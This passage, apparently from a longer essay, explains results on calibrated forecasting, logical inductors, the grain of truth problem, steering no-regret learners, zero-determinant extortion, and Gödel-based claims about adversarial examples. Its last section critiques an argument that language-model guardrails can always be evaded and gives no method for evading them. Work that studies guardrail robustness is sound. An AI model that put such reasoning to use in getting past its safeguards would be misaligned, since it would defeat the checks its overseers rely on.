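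The same is true of choosing actions. Hartline (2026), in *The Economics of No-Regret Learning Algorithms*, considers a learner that chooses deterministically. Each round, an adversary can give the action the learner is about to choose a payoff of 0 and every other action a payoff of 1. The learner never earns anything, although some single action would have earned an average of at least half a point per round. No-regret learners can close this gap in the long run, but only by randomising.

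Dean Foster and Rakesh Vohra proved in the 1990s that a forecaster who randomises her forecasts can be calibrated in the long run against any opponent, provided the opponent chooses each day's weather before seeing the forecast she has drawn.

One way to do this is to toss a coin between two nearly equal forecasts. Suppose the forecaster uses only whole percentages. It can't have rained too rarely on the days when she forecast 0%, or too often on the days when she forecast 100%. If some percentage has an exactly accurate record, she uses that one. Otherwise, there must be two neighbouring percentages where the error changes direction. Perhaps it has rained slightly too often on her 60% days and slightly too rarely on her 61% days. She picks one of these at random. Rain would make her record worse if she picked 60% and better if she picked 61%, and a dry day would do the reverse. If she weights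 the coin correctly, these effects almost cancel on average whatever the weather, so her errors grow too slowly to matter over many days.

The opponent may know her program, her past forecasts and how she weights the coin, but he mustn't see the result of the toss before he chooses the weather. If he did, he could make it rain whenever she forecasts 60% and keep it dry whenever she forecasts 61%. If her program gets its "random" numbers from a formula, an opponent who can run the formula can do the same. Tossing all the coins at the start and reusing the results is also risky, because the opponent may be able to work them out from her past choices.

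Her forecasts can be calibrated without being useful. If an opponent always chooses the weather she considers less likely, nearly all her forecasts end up close to 50%. They are calibrated because it rains on about half the days, but they don't help anyone decide whether to take an umbrella.

### A sentence about its own price

A logical inductor uses no randomness, so anyone with enough time can calculate its prices by running its program. Its opponent can be a sentence of arithmetic instead of another program, because arithmetic can express claims about what programs do. For each day n, we can write a sentence that means "the inductor's price for this sentence on day n is below 80 cents".

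If the price is 70 cents, the sentence is true and a share is worth $1, but at 90 cents the sentence is false and the share is worthless. Every price is therefore wrong by at least 20 cents, and a trader might seem able to profit from this forever.

Garrabrant and colleagues prove that the price on day n approaches 80 cents as n grows, and that the same holds for any other threshold. If the price were often near 70 cents, a trader could buy shares, wait for a proof that the sentences were true, and gain 30 cents on each. If it were often near 90 cents, a trader could profit by selling shares that turned out to be worthless. The price also can't stay just below 80 cents from some day on, because all the later sentences would then be theorems, and an inductor learns to price such a series of theorems close to $1. So the price keeps landing on both sides of 80 cents, while its distance from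 80 cents shrinks towards zero.

Garrabrant and colleagues compare these sentences with the liar paradox and, more closely, with the unexpected hanging paradox, in which a judge tells a prisoner that he will be executed on a day he doesn't expect. If the threshold is 50 cents, such a sentence is true exactly when the inductor assigns it a probability below 50%.

A trader who could buy whenever the price was even slightly below 80 cents, and sell at any higher price, would still make money every day. The definition of a logical inductor excludes this trader because it requires traders' orders to change continuously with prices. This protects the inductor much as hiding the coin protects the forecaster, since the opponent can't react sharply to the detail that decides whether he wins. But this rule belongs to an imaginary market, and a real opponent wouldn't have to follow it.

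### When each tries to predict the other

So far, only the opponent has tried to run the other side's program. Now suppose both players try this in a game called matching pennies. Alice and Bob each choose heads or tails at the same time. Alice wins if the choices match, and Bob wins if they don't.

If Alice tries to predict Bob by running his program, and his program tries to predict her by running hers, the simulations never end. Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano (2015), in *Reflective Oracles*, note that programs in such a cycle can't predict one another by simulation. Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2025), in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*, compare this regress to the scene in *The Princess Bride* where Vizzini tries to work out which cup Westley has poisoned by considering what Westley expects him to think.

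If the game is repeated, the players could learn from each other's past moves instead. In 1993 Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer proved that this can work. Suppose each player starts with beliefs about the other's strategy, updates them by Bayes' theorem, and always does what seems best given those beliefs. Suppose also that each gives some positive probability, however small, to the strategy the other is really using, a condition Kalai and Lehrer call a "grain of truth". Then the players will learn to predict each other, and their play will approach a Nash equilibrium, in which neither could do better by changing strategy alone.

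Some arithmetic shows why a grain is enough. Suppose Bob follows a deterministic strategy to which Alice initially gives a probability of one in a million. She must then give at least that probability to any series of moves he actually makes. Each time she gives his next move a probability of one half or less, the probability of the whole series falls by at least half. Twenty halvings would take it below one in a million, so this can happen at most 19 times, however long they play.

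A computable Bayesian who plays against the diagonal opponent, though, gives his actual move a probability of one half or less in every round, so she must have given his strategy a probability of zero at the start. The patient troll's targets also lacked a grain of truth, since they gave zero probability to the troll going through every theorem.

Giving both players a grain of truth is hard because each player's strategy depends on that player's beliefs. *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) describes a case in which it works. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, each player gains in any single round by defecting, but both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. Suppose each believes that the other will cooperate until some unknown round, or until somebody defects, and will then defect forever. The best response is to cooperate until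 the other seems too likely to defect soon, and then to defect forever, which is the kind of strategy the other player expects. Both will either cooperate forever or end up defecting forever. But if the players also consider "tit for tat", which cooperates first and then copies the other player's last move, the best response is a strategy that neither had considered, so their beliefs no longer contain a grain of truth.

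The grain of truth problem is to find a large set of strategies that also contains the best responses of players who are unsure which strategy from the set they face.

### Why a grain of truth is hard to find

John Nachbar showed in 1997 that this isn't a quirk of tit for tat. As Wyeth and colleagues state his result, which he extended in 2005, no set of strategies for a game like repeated matching pennies can have all of these properties:

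- Each player learns to predict any opponent who uses a strategy from the set.
- The set contains simple variations on its strategies, such as the same strategy with heads and tails swapped.
- For every strategy that randomises, the set has a deterministic one that only makes moves to which the randomising one gives more than some fixed probability.
- Each player has a nearly best response in the set.

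To see roughly why, suppose Alice's best response is in the set and is deterministic. If we swap heads and tails in it, we get another strategy in the set, which Bob might be using. If he is, he does the opposite of Alice in every round, and she always loses. If she had learned to predict him, she would have started to match his moves. This is the diagonal argument again, but Bob needn't know anything about Alice or want to mislead her.

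Foster and Young (2001) give a simple example of the problem in *On the Impossibility of Predicting the Behavior of Rational Agents*. Suppose two players, Alice and Bob, each believe that the other is tossing a biased coin, and try to learn its bias. Given her estimate, Alice will almost never find heads and tails exactly equally good, so in each round she plays one of them for certain. Bob does the same, so neither player ever randomises as the other expects.

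Foster and Young then prove a result that doesn't depend on how the players learn or what they believe at the start. They change the prizes in matching pennies so that, for instance, Alice wins an ice cream cone if both play heads and a milkshake if both play tails. Neither player knows how much the other likes each prize.

Suppose matching on heads is worth $1.03 to Alice, matching on tails is worth $1, and a mismatch costs her $1. She is then indifferent between heads and tails only if she thinks Bob will play heads with probability 2/4.03, or about 49.6%. The first ten rounds could have gone in 4^10, or about a million, ways, so she could have reached at most that many predictions by then. But the value she places on the cone could have been any number in some range, and it gives her no information about what Bob will do, so the probability that one of those predictions makes her exactly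 indifferent is zero.

So Alice plays one side for certain, and Bob does too, by the same reasoning. If both predicted well, each would know the other's move and whoever was about to lose would switch, so at least one of them must be predicting badly.

This argument applies to players who care only about the current round. Patient players could use more complicated strategies, which much of Foster and Young's proof addresses. Roughly, if both players predicted well, they would have to randomise for many rounds in a row, which again requires a coincidence of probability zero. Foster and Young conclude that at least one player never learns to predict and that play doesn't come close to a Nash equilibrium. In an early draft, they claimed that someone is badly wrong in almost every period, but in the published abstract they claim only that this happens "a positive fraction of the time", which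 could be a small fraction.

An outside observer might not notice that two players are failing to predict each other. Foster and Young mention a simple learning rule that responds to the other player's average past behaviour. When both players use it in matching pennies, their average behaviour approaches the equilibrium, even if they never learn to predict each other.

A player who predicts badly may lose many rounds, but she doesn't have to. With the values above, Alice could toss a fair coin in every round and at least break even on average, however clever Bob was. But a perfectly rational player, in Foster and Young's sense, tosses a coin only if nothing else looks better to her. Alice nearly always thinks that one side is slightly better, so she plays that side and gives up the guarantee of at least breaking even on average.

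### An oracle that both players consult

*Reflective Oracles* offers a way for equally capable players to predict each other without an endless chain of simulations. An oracle is an imaginary device that a program can consult while it runs. This one answers questions such as "does this program output 1 with a probability above 50%?", even if that program also consults the oracle. It must answer correctly unless the true probability equals the number in the question, in which case it may answer at random.

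Leike and colleagues show how an oracle that can sometimes answer at random handles a program that defeats every definite prediction. The program queries the oracle about whether its own output is more likely to be 1 or 0, then outputs the opposite of the answer. If the oracle always gave the same answer, it would be wrong. But if it gives each answer half the time, the program outputs 1 with probability exactly 50%, which is when the oracle is allowed to answer at random.

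Matching pennies works in a similar way. Suppose Alice asks the oracle whether Bob is more likely to play heads or tails, and copies the answer. Bob asks the same about Alice and plays the opposite. The only consistent solution is for the oracle to answer both questions at random, so that each player plays heads half the time. Nobody can then predict either player's next move, even though the oracle predicts the probabilities correctly.

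Leike and colleagues use this to solve the grain of truth problem. Their set contains every strategy a program can follow with the help of one particular reflective oracle, including all computable strategies. It also contains best responses to uncertainty about the whole set, because the oracle can help calculate them. Wyeth and colleagues, who include two of the 2016 paper's three authors, found that the paper hadn't fully proved that such players meet Kalai and Lehrer's conditions, and supplied a proof. Bayesian players who know what repeated game they are playing and share the oracle therefore learn to predict each other.

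This is consistent with the impossibility results. The set lacks Nachbar's third property because it contains a randomising strategy that no deterministic strategy in the set can imitate. Foster and Young's proof doesn't apply because it needs payoffs that can be any real number in a range, whereas here the payoffs must be numbers a program can calculate. The oracle's random answers can then adjust the players' beliefs until heads and tails look exactly equally good.

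Players who don't know the game may still play badly. In an example from Leike and colleagues, one player of matching pennies repeats "heads, heads, tails" forever and the other always plays heads. The first wins two thirds of the rounds, although either could win every round by responding to the other's pattern. Each believes that if they departed from their own pattern, they would very probably never win again, so neither tries it. Leike and colleagues prove that players avoid such traps if they use Thompson sampling, which means picking a hypothesis at random according to one's current beliefs, acting on it for a while and then picking again.

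No program can calculate a reflective oracle's answers to any desired accuracy. At best, a program can produce estimates that eventually converge, a kind that Mercier and colleagues considered useless for finite beings. Wyeth and colleagues also find it hard to justify assuming that all players use the same oracle, though they speculate that this might be reasonable for members of a common culture.

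*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) extends the approach to agents that are part of the world they predict. Its agents use a universal predictor with an oracle that answers questions about the predictor itself. The worlds the predictor considers include some that contain agents using it. The paper proves that such a predictor exists, but the agents still rely on a common oracle, so the result doesn't show that two separately built reasoners would come to predict each other.

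### Who can run whom, and who moves last

Equal ability alone doesn't protect a reasoner from defeat. Suppose Alice's program takes an hour to choose heads or tails, without tossing a coin, and Bob has a copy. With an hour and one second, he can run it to learn her choice and win every round, although his computer is no better than hers. He has this advantage because only he can run the other player's program. If Alice also had his program, and each program tried to run the other, neither would finish in time.

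Moving last can matter more than computing power. If Bob has to put his penny on the table before Alice chooses, she can win every round by looking at it, even if he is vastly more intelligent. The diagonal opponent gets the same advantage by using his computing power to run the predictor's program and see its move before he makes his own.

If Alice chooses by flipping a fair coin that Bob can't see or predict, he loses both advantages. She then wins half the rounds on average against any opponent, even one with unlimited computing power who knows her program. But she also wins only half the rounds on average against someone who always plays heads.

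## Can a learner be steered over many rounds of play?

No-regret learners favour the actions that have done well so far, but choose partly at random so that an opponent can't predict each move. The opponent's moves, however, help determine which actions have done well. Over many rounds, he may be able to use this to make the learner play badly.

### Learning from a running total

A learner's regret is how much more it would have earned by playing the best single action in every round, given the opponent's moves. A no-regret learner's regret per round shrinks towards zero as the game goes on, whatever the opponent does.

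Exponential weights, a standard no-regret algorithm, keeps a weight for each action and raises it by a fixed percentage for every point that the action earned or would have earned. It then picks an action at random, with probability proportional to its weight. Over 10,000 rounds with three actions and payoffs between 0 and 1, a well-tuned version falls short of the best single action by at most about 0.02 points a round, according to a formula that Hartline gives.

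Exponential weights is also "mean-based", meaning it hardly ever plays an action whose total payoff so far is well below another's. Several other common no-regret algorithms are mean-based too.

Deng, Schneider and Sivan (2019), in *Strategizing against No-regret Learners*, work out how much an opponent can earn if he knows he is facing a no-regret learner. Here is one of their games, with 0.1 in place of a small number that depends on the learner's algorithm. The opponent chooses a row and the learner chooses a column. Each cell gives the opponent's payoff, then the learner's.

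| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 0, 0.1 | −2, −1 | −2, 0 |
| Bottom | 0, −1 | −2, 1 | 2, 0 |

The opponent most wants to play Bottom while the learner plays Right. But if the learner expects Bottom, it prefers Middle, and the opponent then loses 2 points.

To find the Stackelberg value, suppose he has to announce how often he will play Top, and the learner then chooses its best reply. If he plays Top less than half the time, the learner replies with Middle and he loses 2 points a round. If he plays Top between half and ten elevenths of the time, the learner replies with Right, and he earns nothing at exactly half and loses points above that. If he plays Top more than ten elevenths of the time, the learner replies with Left and he earns nothing. The most he can earn is 0, which is the Stackelberg value.

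### What the opponent can count on

Deng and colleagues prove that an opponent can always earn about the Stackelberg value per round against a no-regret learner, even if he doesn't know which algorithm it uses. He works out the strategy he would have announced, adjusts it very slightly so that the reply he wants is strictly the learner's best, and plays it in every round. Any other reply then costs the learner at least some fixed amount, so a no-regret learner can choose other replies in only a vanishing share of the rounds. (The proof assumes that the learner has no pointless actions, meaning ones that some mixture of its other actions always matches or beats.)

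This already gives the opponent an advantage, since the Stackelberg value is at least what he would get in a Nash equilibrium and often more.

A player trying to steer the learner sometimes can't get more than the Stackelberg value. In matching pennies, and in any other game where the two payoffs always add up to the same amount, he can only gain what the learner loses. The learner does about as well as its best single action would have done, which is enough to hold him to that value.

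He also can't do better than the Stackelberg value if the learner has only two actions. The shop's ordering program, for example, had only two suppliers to choose from. The supplier that started cheap and then raised its price would have taken in practically the same by charging just under $10 every week.

### A history that misleads the learner

With three actions, the opponent can sometimes do much better. In the game above, suppose he plays Top for 500 rounds and then Bottom for 500. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose the learner begins with Left and then always plays the action with the highest total payoff so far. A mean-based no-regret learner would do nearly the same here but switch more gradually.

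| Rounds | Opponent plays | Learner plays | Opponent earns | Totals for Left, Middle and Right at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–500 | Top | Left | 0 | 50, −500, 0 |
| 501–550 | Bottom | Left | 0 | 0, −450, 0 |
| 551–1,000 | Bottom | Right | 900 | −450, 0, 0 |

From round 501, Middle would earn the learner a point every round. Someone who joined the game then would soon see this. But the learner's total for Middle is −500 after the first half, and the total takes the whole second half to get back to zero. Until then, the learner plays Right, which earns it nothing and earns the opponent 2 points a round.

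Over the whole game he averages 0.9 points a round, although the Stackelberg value is 0. If we replace the 0.1 in the table with a smaller number, his average gets closer to 1.

The learner's regret is zero. It gained 50 points, lost them and then broke even, for a total of 0, and none of the three actions would have earned more than 0 over the thousand rounds. So it met its no-regret guarantee even though the opponent exploited it for nearly half the game.

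The opponent can fix his plan in advance, without watching the learner, and Deng and colleagues show that the same plan works against every mean-based algorithm. He can do this because the learner's totals are nearly all he needs to predict its play, and he can calculate them from his own moves. They describe his task as steering a point whose position represents the differences between the totals. With three actions, the point moves on a flat surface with three regions, one for each action the learner might play, and he wants it to spend as long as possible where it suits him. They don't know how to find the best route in general, but they conjecture that he never needs more stretches of constant play than the learner has actions, though he may have to repeat them in a cycle.

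### A separate record for each action

Ordinary regret compares the learner's earnings with those of someone who plays one action in every round. Swap regret, a stricter measure, groups the rounds by the action the learner played and measures how much more the learner would have earned in each group by playing some other action throughout that group.

In the example, the learner played Left in 550 rounds, and no other action would have done better over those rounds. It played Right in the other 450, all against Bottom, and Middle would have earned 450 more points over those rounds. The learner's swap regret is therefore 450 points, or 0.45 a round, while its ordinary regret is zero.

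Deng and colleagues prove that an opponent can't average more than about the Stackelberg value against a learner whose swap regret per round goes to zero. In the rounds where such a learner plays Right, the opponent plays Top some fraction of the time and Bottom the rest. Since the learner has almost no swap regret, Right must be nearly its best reply to that mixture. But then the opponent could have announced the mixture and got the same reply, so he averages no more than about the Stackelberg value over these rounds. The same is true of the rounds in which the learner plays Left or Middle, and so of the whole game.

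This also explains why learners with two actions are safe. If the learner has only Left and Right, replacing every Left with Right is the same as playing Right in every round, and ordinary regret already includes that comparison.

Hartline describes a way to build a learner with low swap regret out of ordinary no-regret algorithms. The learner runs one copy of the algorithm for each action. In every round, each copy recommends an action, and the learner follows one copy chosen at random. It sets the probabilities so that it is as likely to follow the copy for Right, for example, as it is to play Right. Each copy therefore records how the alternatives would have done in the rounds when the learner was playing that copy's action.

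Against such a learner, the opponent's plan fails soon after he switches to Bottom. The learner hardly played Right in the first half, so the copy for Right has recorded no large loss for Middle and recommends it after a few rounds of Bottom. The learner then plays Middle, and the opponent loses about 2 points a round instead of gaining 2.

A learner must keep its swap regret low to be protected in every game of this sort. Mansour, Mohri and colleagues (2022) prove in *Strategizing against Learners in Bayesian Games* that if an algorithm ever has a swap regret of R points, then in some game an opponent can earn R/2 points more than the Stackelberg value against it.

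### How long the protection takes

These guarantees, like the one for logical inductors, apply in the long run. An example from Hartline shows how long that may be. Suppose that when the opponent plays Up, he gets $1 if the learner chooses Left, and the learner gets one cent if it chooses Right. All other payoffs are zero. The opponent's Stackelberg value is 0, because a learner that knows he is playing Up will choose Right to get the cent.

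But a learner that plays Left half the time against Up has a swap regret of only half a cent a round, while the opponent earns 50 cents a round from it. Its swap regret has to fall to a tenth of a cent a round to bring the opponent's earnings down to 10 cents. If the learner's algorithm has to allow for payoffs of up to $1, the best limit on swap regret that Hartline mentions guarantees this only after about 5.5 million rounds. The learner may well respond to the one-cent difference in its payoffs much sooner, but we can't count on it. With more lopsided payoffs, the guarantee takes even longer.

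### Private information and several learners

So far the learner's payoffs have been the same in every round. In a Bayesian game, the learner has private information that can change from round to round, such as how much it values an item the opponent is selling.

Suppose a buyer values an item at $1 on half of the days and at $2 on the others. A seller who sets a fixed price can average $1 a day, either by charging $1 and always selling or by charging $2 and selling half the time. But Mark Braverman and colleagues showed in 2018 that if the buyer uses a mean-based algorithm to bid, the seller can design an auction that changes over time and takes nearly the whole value of the item, which in this example averages $1.50 a day.

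Mansour and colleagues show that running a separate low-swap-regret algorithm for each value the buyer might place on the item doesn't always protect the buyer, since an opponent can still beat the Stackelberg value in some simple games. They propose a stricter measure that compares entire plans, each specifying what to do for every possible piece of private information. A learner that does well by this measure is safe, but with three actions and twenty possible pieces of information there are about 3.5 billion plans, and the running time of their algorithm grows with that number. They suspect that no method can avoid this. Hartline adds that low swap regret also isn't enough in extensive-form games such as poker, where players take several turns and may learn things along the way.

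An opponent who faces several learners at once may have less control. D'Andrea (2022), in *Playing Against No-Regret Players*, considers two learners who each earn a point if they make the same choice, A or B. A third player earns a point if they both choose B, but he can't affect what they do. If the learners start with A, neither has any reason to regret it, and they can go on choosing A forever. The third player then earns nothing, although his Stackelberg value is 1 if we assume that the learners settle on the outcome he likes best. D'Andrea proves that a player in this position can still secure a lower amount, even if the learners coordinate in the way that suits him least.

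### When manipulation helps both sides

The learner in the three-action game would have done better to resist, but resisting isn't always better. Two changes to the payoff table show this. The learner now gets one extra point whenever the opponent plays Bottom, whichever action the learner chooses. The opponent now gets 0.1 rather than 0 when he plays Top and the learner plays Left.

Against a learner with low swap regret, the opponent now does best by playing Top forever. The learner replies with Left, and they each earn 0.1 points a round. Against a mean-based learner, the opponent can repeat his plan of 500 rounds of Top followed by 500 of Bottom. The extra point is the same for all three actions, so it doesn't change which has the highest total, and the learner plays as before. The opponent now averages 0.95 points a round and the learner averages 0.5. The mean-based learner still makes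 the wrong choice in 500 rounds, but it earns five times as much as the low-swap-regret learner, which nobody can manipulate, because its mistakes give the opponent a reason to play Bottom.

Arunachaleswaran, Collina and Schneider (2024), in *Pareto-Optimal Algorithms for Learning in Games*, mention that the same thing can happen with contracts and ask which algorithm a learner should use if it doesn't know what its opponent wants. One algorithm Pareto-dominates another if the learner does at least as well with it against every possible opponent and clearly better against some. In some games, exponential weights and several similar algorithms are Pareto-dominated, so a learner that knows its own payoffs has no good reason to use them there. No algorithm Pareto-dominates one with low swap regret.

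However, there are infinitely many other algorithms that nothing dominates. Arunachaleswaran and colleagues compare them by their "menus", the average outcomes that an opponent can bring about against them. All algorithms with low swap regret have the same menu in the long run, and every no-regret algorithm's menu contains it. A learner can start from this smallest menu and add outcomes that it would like an opponent to choose, such as the one in our example.

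A later paper, *Learning to Play Against Unknown Opponents* (Arunachaleswaran, Collina and Schneider, 2025), shows how to do this efficiently for a learner that knows what its opponent might want and how likely each possibility is. The algorithm in effect offers each type of opponent a pattern of play, and switches to a low-swap-regret algorithm if the opponent departs from it. So a learner that knows something about its opponent may gain by letting the opponent steer it within limits. If it knows nothing about the opponent, low swap regret seems safer.

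### Extortion

Regret, as we have defined it, takes the opponent's moves as given, even though he might have moved differently if the learner had. This matters in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Suppose each player gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, and if only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets nothing. In any single round, defecting earns more whatever the other player does, so a no-regret learner ends up defecting nearly all the time. It can't discover that cooperating in one round might persuade the other player to cooperate in later ones.

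A player who cares about long-run averages can discover this, but another player can then exploit it. *Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent* (Press and Dyson, 2012) describes strategies that let one player claim an unfair share of the points, whatever the other does. They belong to a family called "zero-determinant" strategies, after the mathematics behind them, and require memory of only the last round. Here is one that Alice could use against Bob.

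| Last round | Alice's points | Bob's points | Chance that Alice cooperates next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperated | 3 | 3 | 22/26 |
| Only Alice cooperated | 0 | 5 | 13/26 |
| Only Bob cooperated | 5 | 0 | 7/26 |
| Neither cooperated | 1 | 1 | 0 |

In the long run, Alice's average gain over the 1 point of mutual defection is three times Bob's. To see why, take Alice's chance of cooperating in the next round and subtract 1 if she cooperated in the last one. After both cooperate, this gives 22/26 − 1, or −4/26. In the other three cases it gives −13/26, +7/26 and 0. Over a long game these changes have to average out to zero, because Alice can't keep cooperating more and more, or less and less, forever. But she has chosen her chances so that each change is exactly 1/26 of

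(Alice's points − 1) − 3 × (Bob's points − 1)

After both cooperate, for example, the expression is 2 − 6 = −4. It must therefore average zero as well, so Alice's average gain is three times Bob's, however Bob plays.

If Bob always defects, he and Alice each average 1 point. If he always cooperates, he averages about 1.9 and Alice about 3.7. No other way of playing gets him more, although he would average 3 if they both always cooperated.

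Suppose Bob merely adapts, trying small changes to his play and keeping those that raise his own average score. Each change he keeps raises Alice's average by three times as much as his. His score keeps rising until he always cooperates. Press and Dyson conclude that giving in is the best response for a player of this kind.

Alice can also fix Bob's average score. If her chances of cooperating in the four cases are 3/4, 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4, Bob averages 2 points whatever he does, so his average gives him nothing to learn from.

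### A victim who understands

Press and Dyson say that only a player with a "theory of mind" about his opponent can do better against extortion. If Bob works out that Alice is extorting him, he is like the responder in an ultimatum game, where one player proposes how to split some money and the other can accept or leave both with nothing. Bob can refuse to cooperate until Alice offers better terms. Always defecting lowers his score by about 0.9 points a round and hers by about 2.7.

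Bob can use sabotage to bargain only if Alice is paying attention and he knows it. *Strategies for the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2021) discusses the case in which, in Press and Dyson's phrase, she "goes to lunch" and leaves her strategy running. Bob can still give in or sabotage both scores, but sabotage won't get him a better offer because Alice isn't there to make one. She benefits from being unable to respond, much as a player in a Stackelberg game benefits from announcing a strategy he can't take back.

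Bob could try extortion too. Each player's gain would then have to be three times the other's, which is possible only if both gains are zero. The Aperiodical, a mathematics blog, describes the result as a rut of constant defection.

A learner can sometimes resist Alice without insight. A no-regret learner that always defects holds her to 1 point, though it would do the same to a partner who wanted to cooperate. Tit for tat, which copies the other player's last move, does better. It always gets nearly the same average score as its partner. Against Alice's strategy, both players therefore average 1 point, but two tit-for-tat players who start by cooperating get 3 points each.

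### How extortion fares

This helps to explain why extortion does badly in an evolving population. In a population of tit-for-tat players, a lone extortioner averages 1 point while everyone else averages about 3. Extortioners prosper among players who give in, but as they spread they meet each other more often, and earn only 1 point when they do. *Evolutionary instability of Zero Determinant strategies demonstrates that winning isn’t everything (2012)* concludes that zero-determinant strategies are generally unstable for reasons like these. They can succeed if they recognise one another and play differently against each other, but only until other strategies evolve to defeat the recognition.

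Computer tournaments have had mixed results. *The Art of War* mentions one, run by Alexander Stewart and Joshua Plotkin, in which some zero-determinant strategies did very well. But some of these strategies are generous rather than extortionate, and tournament results depend heavily on which other strategies are entered. Glynatsi, Knight and Harper (2024), in *Properties of winning Iterated Prisoner’s Dilemma strategies*, ran thousands of tournaments with 195 strategies and found none that did well in every kind of tournament.

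Experiments with people have also produced conflicting results. In 2014 Christian Hilbe and colleagues had volunteers play against extortionate and generous strategies. The volunteers tended to retaliate against extortion and keep cooperating with generous partners, which seemed to refute the prediction that extortion would earn more. But in a later experiment, *Extortion outperforms generosity in iterated Prisoners' Dilemma* (2015), extortion did earn more. The paper suggests that Hilbe's volunteers may have had too little chance to learn. If so, people may resist at first and give in once they have seen that resisting lowers their own earnings, as Press and Dyson's adaptive player would.

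Learning programs can also discover extortion without anyone describing it to them. Most programs that learn to play against each other try to improve their own play and ignore how their moves affect what the other learns. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) describes how researchers instead used a method called M-FOS to train agents to influence their opponents' learning. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, these agents arrived at zero-determinant extortion on their own.

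*SODE* (Jung, Oh and colleagues, 2026) tested language models as possible victims in 30-round games against two extortionate and two generous strategies. The models were small and open, with roughly 7 to 12 billion parameters, so larger ones may behave differently. Models trained mainly to follow instructions often kept cooperating with partners who exploited them. Models trained to reason at length tended instead to chase immediate points and give up cooperation that would have earned them more later. A brief reminder to maximise their total over all the rounds made several of the reasoning models more willing to cooperate with partners who cooperated in return.

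## Do these theorems show that machine learning models will always be manipulable?

The theorems about trolls, bookmakers and opponents who run a copy of their target don't show that machine learning models will always be manipulable. A few papers use the same results in logic to argue that they will be, or something close to it, but the papers with the strongest claims don't fully prove them.

A bad input can exist without anybody being able to find it, and it may do no harm if found. A safe with a 40-digit combination has an input that opens it, but a thief who tried a billion combinations a second would almost certainly not find it in the lifetime of the universe. Opening the safe would also do no harm if it were empty.

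### Gödel's sentence as an ambiguous input

More than one rule can fit the same data. After seeing 2, 4, 8, a pupil may write 16, by doubling, or 14, by adding 2, then 4, then 6. Qi and Han (2020) build their argument on this in *Gödel's Sentence Is An Adversarial Example But Unsolvable*. They call a rule that sorts every possible object into classes an "explanation", and call it "natural" if it fits how people understand reality. They define an adversarial example as an object on which natural explanations disagree even though they all fit the data.

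Their main illustration is a data set with two classes of logical formulas: millions that are true whatever their parts mean, and millions that are contradictions. Every formula in the first class also has a proof in a weak logical system with four axioms, so a learner might pick up either "true" or "provable in this system". Peirce's law, ((p → q) → p) → p, is true in every row of its truth table but has no proof in the weak system, so the data don't determine which class it belongs to.

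Gödel's sentence plays the same role in arithmetic, because it is true but PA can't prove it. If we add it to the axioms, the stronger system has its own Gödel sentence, and so does every system we build by repeating this. Qi and Han conclude that neither more data nor a better learning algorithm can get rid of this kind of adversarial example.

The result follows almost entirely from Qi and Han's definition. If every object that the data leave undecided counts as an adversarial example, it isn't surprising that some always remain. The altered panda seems to fall outside this definition. Nobody doubted what the picture showed, and a rule that calls it a gibbon because of changes too small to see hardly conforms to how people understand reality. Qi and Han wanted a broad definition partly because some unaltered photographs also fool classifiers. That motive is reasonable, but it doesn't show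 that what is true of Gödel's sentence is also true of photographs.

Inputs of the kind they define exist and are easy to find, because Gödel's proof shows how to write one. It is hard to see what harm these inputs do, since a program that misclassifies a sentence of arithmetic doesn't put anyone in danger.

Qi and Han also prove that no program can confirm every case in which a learner has learned exactly the intended function. The proof uses a learner that ignores its data and always produces the same program. Confirming that this learner has succeeded would require confirming that two arbitrary programs behave alike, which no program can always do. This limits what we can check, but it doesn't show that any learner gets anything wrong. The result also depends on inputs of unlimited length. A classifier for colour photographs of 224 by 224 pixels has about 10^362,500 possible inputs, so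 in principle a finite table could list the right answer for each. Nobody could build a table that large, but that limit doesn't come from incompleteness.

### A theorem about guardrails

Companies use filters and rules called guardrails to block forbidden requests to language models and forbidden answers from them. In *Robust AI Security and Alignment*, Vassilev (2025) argues from Gödel's theorem that no guardrails can withstand every deliberate attempt to get around them. In his set-up, a policy specifies which prompts a model must refuse. A checker receives a statement and a proposed proof, and approves the statement only if it is true and the checker can verify the proof. His main theorem is that for any checker, there is some true statement about the forbidden prompts that it will never approve, whatever proof it receives. He concludes that for any policy, some prompts will evade it.

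The truth in question is about the length of programs. A short program can print a million 7s, but some strings need a program about as long as themselves. There are only finitely many programs of up to a billion bits, and each prints at most one prompt. There are infinitely many forbidden prompts, so the statement "every program that prints x is longer than a billion bits" must be true for some forbidden prompt x.

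Suppose the checker approved a proof of such a statement. We could then write a program that searches through all forbidden prompts and all possible proofs until it finds a proof of this kind that the checker approves, then prints the prompt the proof is about. The program would need only some fixed instructions and the number one billion, which takes 30 bits to write down, so it would be far shorter than a billion bits. But it would print a prompt that no program that short can print. This is a contradiction, so the checker never approves a proof of any such statement. Vassilev takes this version of Gödel's theorem from the mathematician Gregory Chaitin.

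This theorem doesn't imply that every policy can be evaded by some prompt. To block a prompt, a guardrail has to detect that the policy forbids it, but doesn't have to determine the length of the shortest program that prints it. For example, a policy might be to refuse every prompt that contains the word "bomb". Infinitely many prompts contain it, so the theorem applies, and there are facts about their complexity that the checker can never prove. But a simple text search enforces this policy perfectly. The search in Vassilev's proof also has to identify the forbidden prompts of each length, and a guardrail that could do the same could block them all.

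Real models accept only prompts up to some maximum length, and Vassilev offers a version of the theorem for them. His proof includes the case where short programs can print all the forbidden prompts. The statement about length is false in that case. Vassilev counts the checker's failure to approve it as satisfying the theorem, but the theorem is about a true statement that the checker can't prove. With a maximum length, a finite list of the forbidden prompts would also be a perfect guardrail, though the list would be impossibly long.

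So the theorem doesn't establish that an undetectable forbidden prompt exists. Vassilev himself notes that the proof gives attackers no method for finding such prompts, and he advises defenders to keep looking for new harmful prompts and updating their policies. *On the Fundamental Impossibility of Hallucination Control in Large Language Models* (2025), which has its own impossibility result, makes a more careful comparison to Gödel, offering it only as a "historical analogy".

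### When a perfect guard can exist

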